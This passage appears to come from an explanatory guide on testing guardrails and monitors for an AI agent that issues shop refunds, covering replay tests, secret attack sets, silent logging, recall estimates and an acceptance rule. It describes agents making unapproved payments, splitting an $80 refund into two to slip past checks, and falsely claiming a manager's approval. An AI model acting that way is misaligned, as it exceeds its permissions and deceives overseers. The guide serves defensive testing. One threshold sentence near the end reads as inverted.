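The ClawSafety cases involve financial operations, and a run counts as unsafe if the final reply indicates that the agent completed a harmful one. Blocking that reply would count as a success even if the money was already gone. The same would be true of run A, where the agent pays the $80 before writing its reply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their guardrail can't prevent harm from earlier side effects, and recommend adding checks on selected tool calls, limits on permissions and human approval for risky actions.

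The check also takes time. On ClawSafety, AgentDoG 1.5 needs nearly 9 seconds for its full output, compared with about 0.1 seconds for Llama Guard 3. Its first token arrives in about 0.3 seconds, but it writes an analysis as well as a verdict, about 409 tokens at 0.02 seconds each. Running it before each of 20 tool calls would add about three minutes to a run. The shop could use a fast written rule at the refund call and keep the slow judge for replies whose wording could do harm, such as the denial in run E.

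### A test plan

The builder can first test the guardrail by replaying recorded runs through it and comparing its flags with human labels. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) applies several guard policies to the same proposed actions, so any difference in the results comes from the policies and not the agent. The recordings should include plenty of ordinary work to measure false alarms. The same paper cites an earlier finding that formal monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

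A replay should give the monitor only the information it would have had at the time. Felicia and colleagues show it one step at a time and ask for a verdict before the action takes effect. They count only the first flag, and give no credit for timing if it comes before the agent has done anything wrong. This exposed poor timing in the 847 text patterns. They flagged 86.1% of the unsafe runs, but only 23% of those flags came within three steps after the agent first went wrong, about the share expected from flagging steps at random.

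Recorded runs can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so the builder needs to run the agent live with a dummy refund tool and see whether it asks staff for approval or splits the $80 refund into two payments.

The guardrail also has to be tested on tasks that its developers have never seen. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode, it gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others secret. Anthropic strengthened the guardrail, and Apollo tested it again on the secret set. The strengthened guardrail caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had caught, which a test on only the old failures would not have shown.

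The choice of tasks can greatly change a test's result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, a much higher share than in Anthropic's own test. The figure calls for caution because it comes from a secondary account, but the shop should still include vague messages such as "Please sort this out" in its tests.

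The next step is to run the guardrail silently on live traffic, where it records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails* has a logging mode for this, and Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate this way. Staff review the flags to measure the guardrail's precision in real use. The guardrail provides no protection during this period, so the shop should keep approving refunds by hand.

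To estimate misses, reviewers also have to read some of the runs that the guardrail did not flag. Suppose that 12,000 runs in a month include a refund. The guardrail flags 150 of them, and reviewers confirm 60. They then read a random 600 of the other 11,850 and find two unapproved refunds:

estimated misses = 11,850 × 2 / 600 ≈ 40

estimated recall = 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

With only two cases to go on, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 143, which puts recall anywhere from 93% down to 30%. Reading more runs narrows the range. Sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold also helps, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. For refunds, the shop can count the misses directly by comparing every payment in its ledger with the approval records, but it has no such ledger for misleading replies about heaters.

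Finally, the builder repeats the tests after every change to the agent's model, the monitor's model, a prompt, a tool or a rule. Results can go out of date quickly. When Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which might change the results. Keeping the test runs and all other settings fixed lets the builder tell which change caused a difference.

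### An acceptance rule for run A

The shop could adopt this rule for the guardrail on its refund tool. The guardrail may start holding payments when it meets all five conditions:

1. In 300 replayed variations on run A, it holds every unapproved payment before the money leaves. The variations include two $40 refunds on one order, an empty reasoning trace, and an agent that wrongly claims a manager agreed.
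2. It holds none of 600 refunds that staff had approved or that kept the order's total at or below $50.
3. It holds any refund that would take the order's total above $50 if it can't read the approval records.
4. In live tests with a dummy refund tool, the agent does not get an unapproved payment through by trying again.
5. During two weeks of silent operation, the shop's ledger contains no unapproved refund above the limit that the guardrail would have passed.

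With no misses in 300 independent cases, the shop can be 95% confident that the miss rate on similar cases is below about 1%. With no false alarms in 600, it can be equally confident that the false positive rate is below about 0.5%. Both bounds require variations that really differ, because 300 copies of run A with new order numbers would be little more than one test.

A held payment goes to a member of staff, along with the order, the amount and the $50 rule. The shop repeats the first four tests after each change. If the guardrail fails any of them, the shop goes back to approving every refund by hand.

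An LLM judge that reads the reasoning trace has a separate threshold, and the shop should only log its flags if fewer than 3.6% of them are right. Above that level, a flag can hold the refund while a member of staff checks for approval. Run B never reaches the refund tool, so the customer gets an answer without delay even if the judge flags the doubt expressed in the agent's reasoning.
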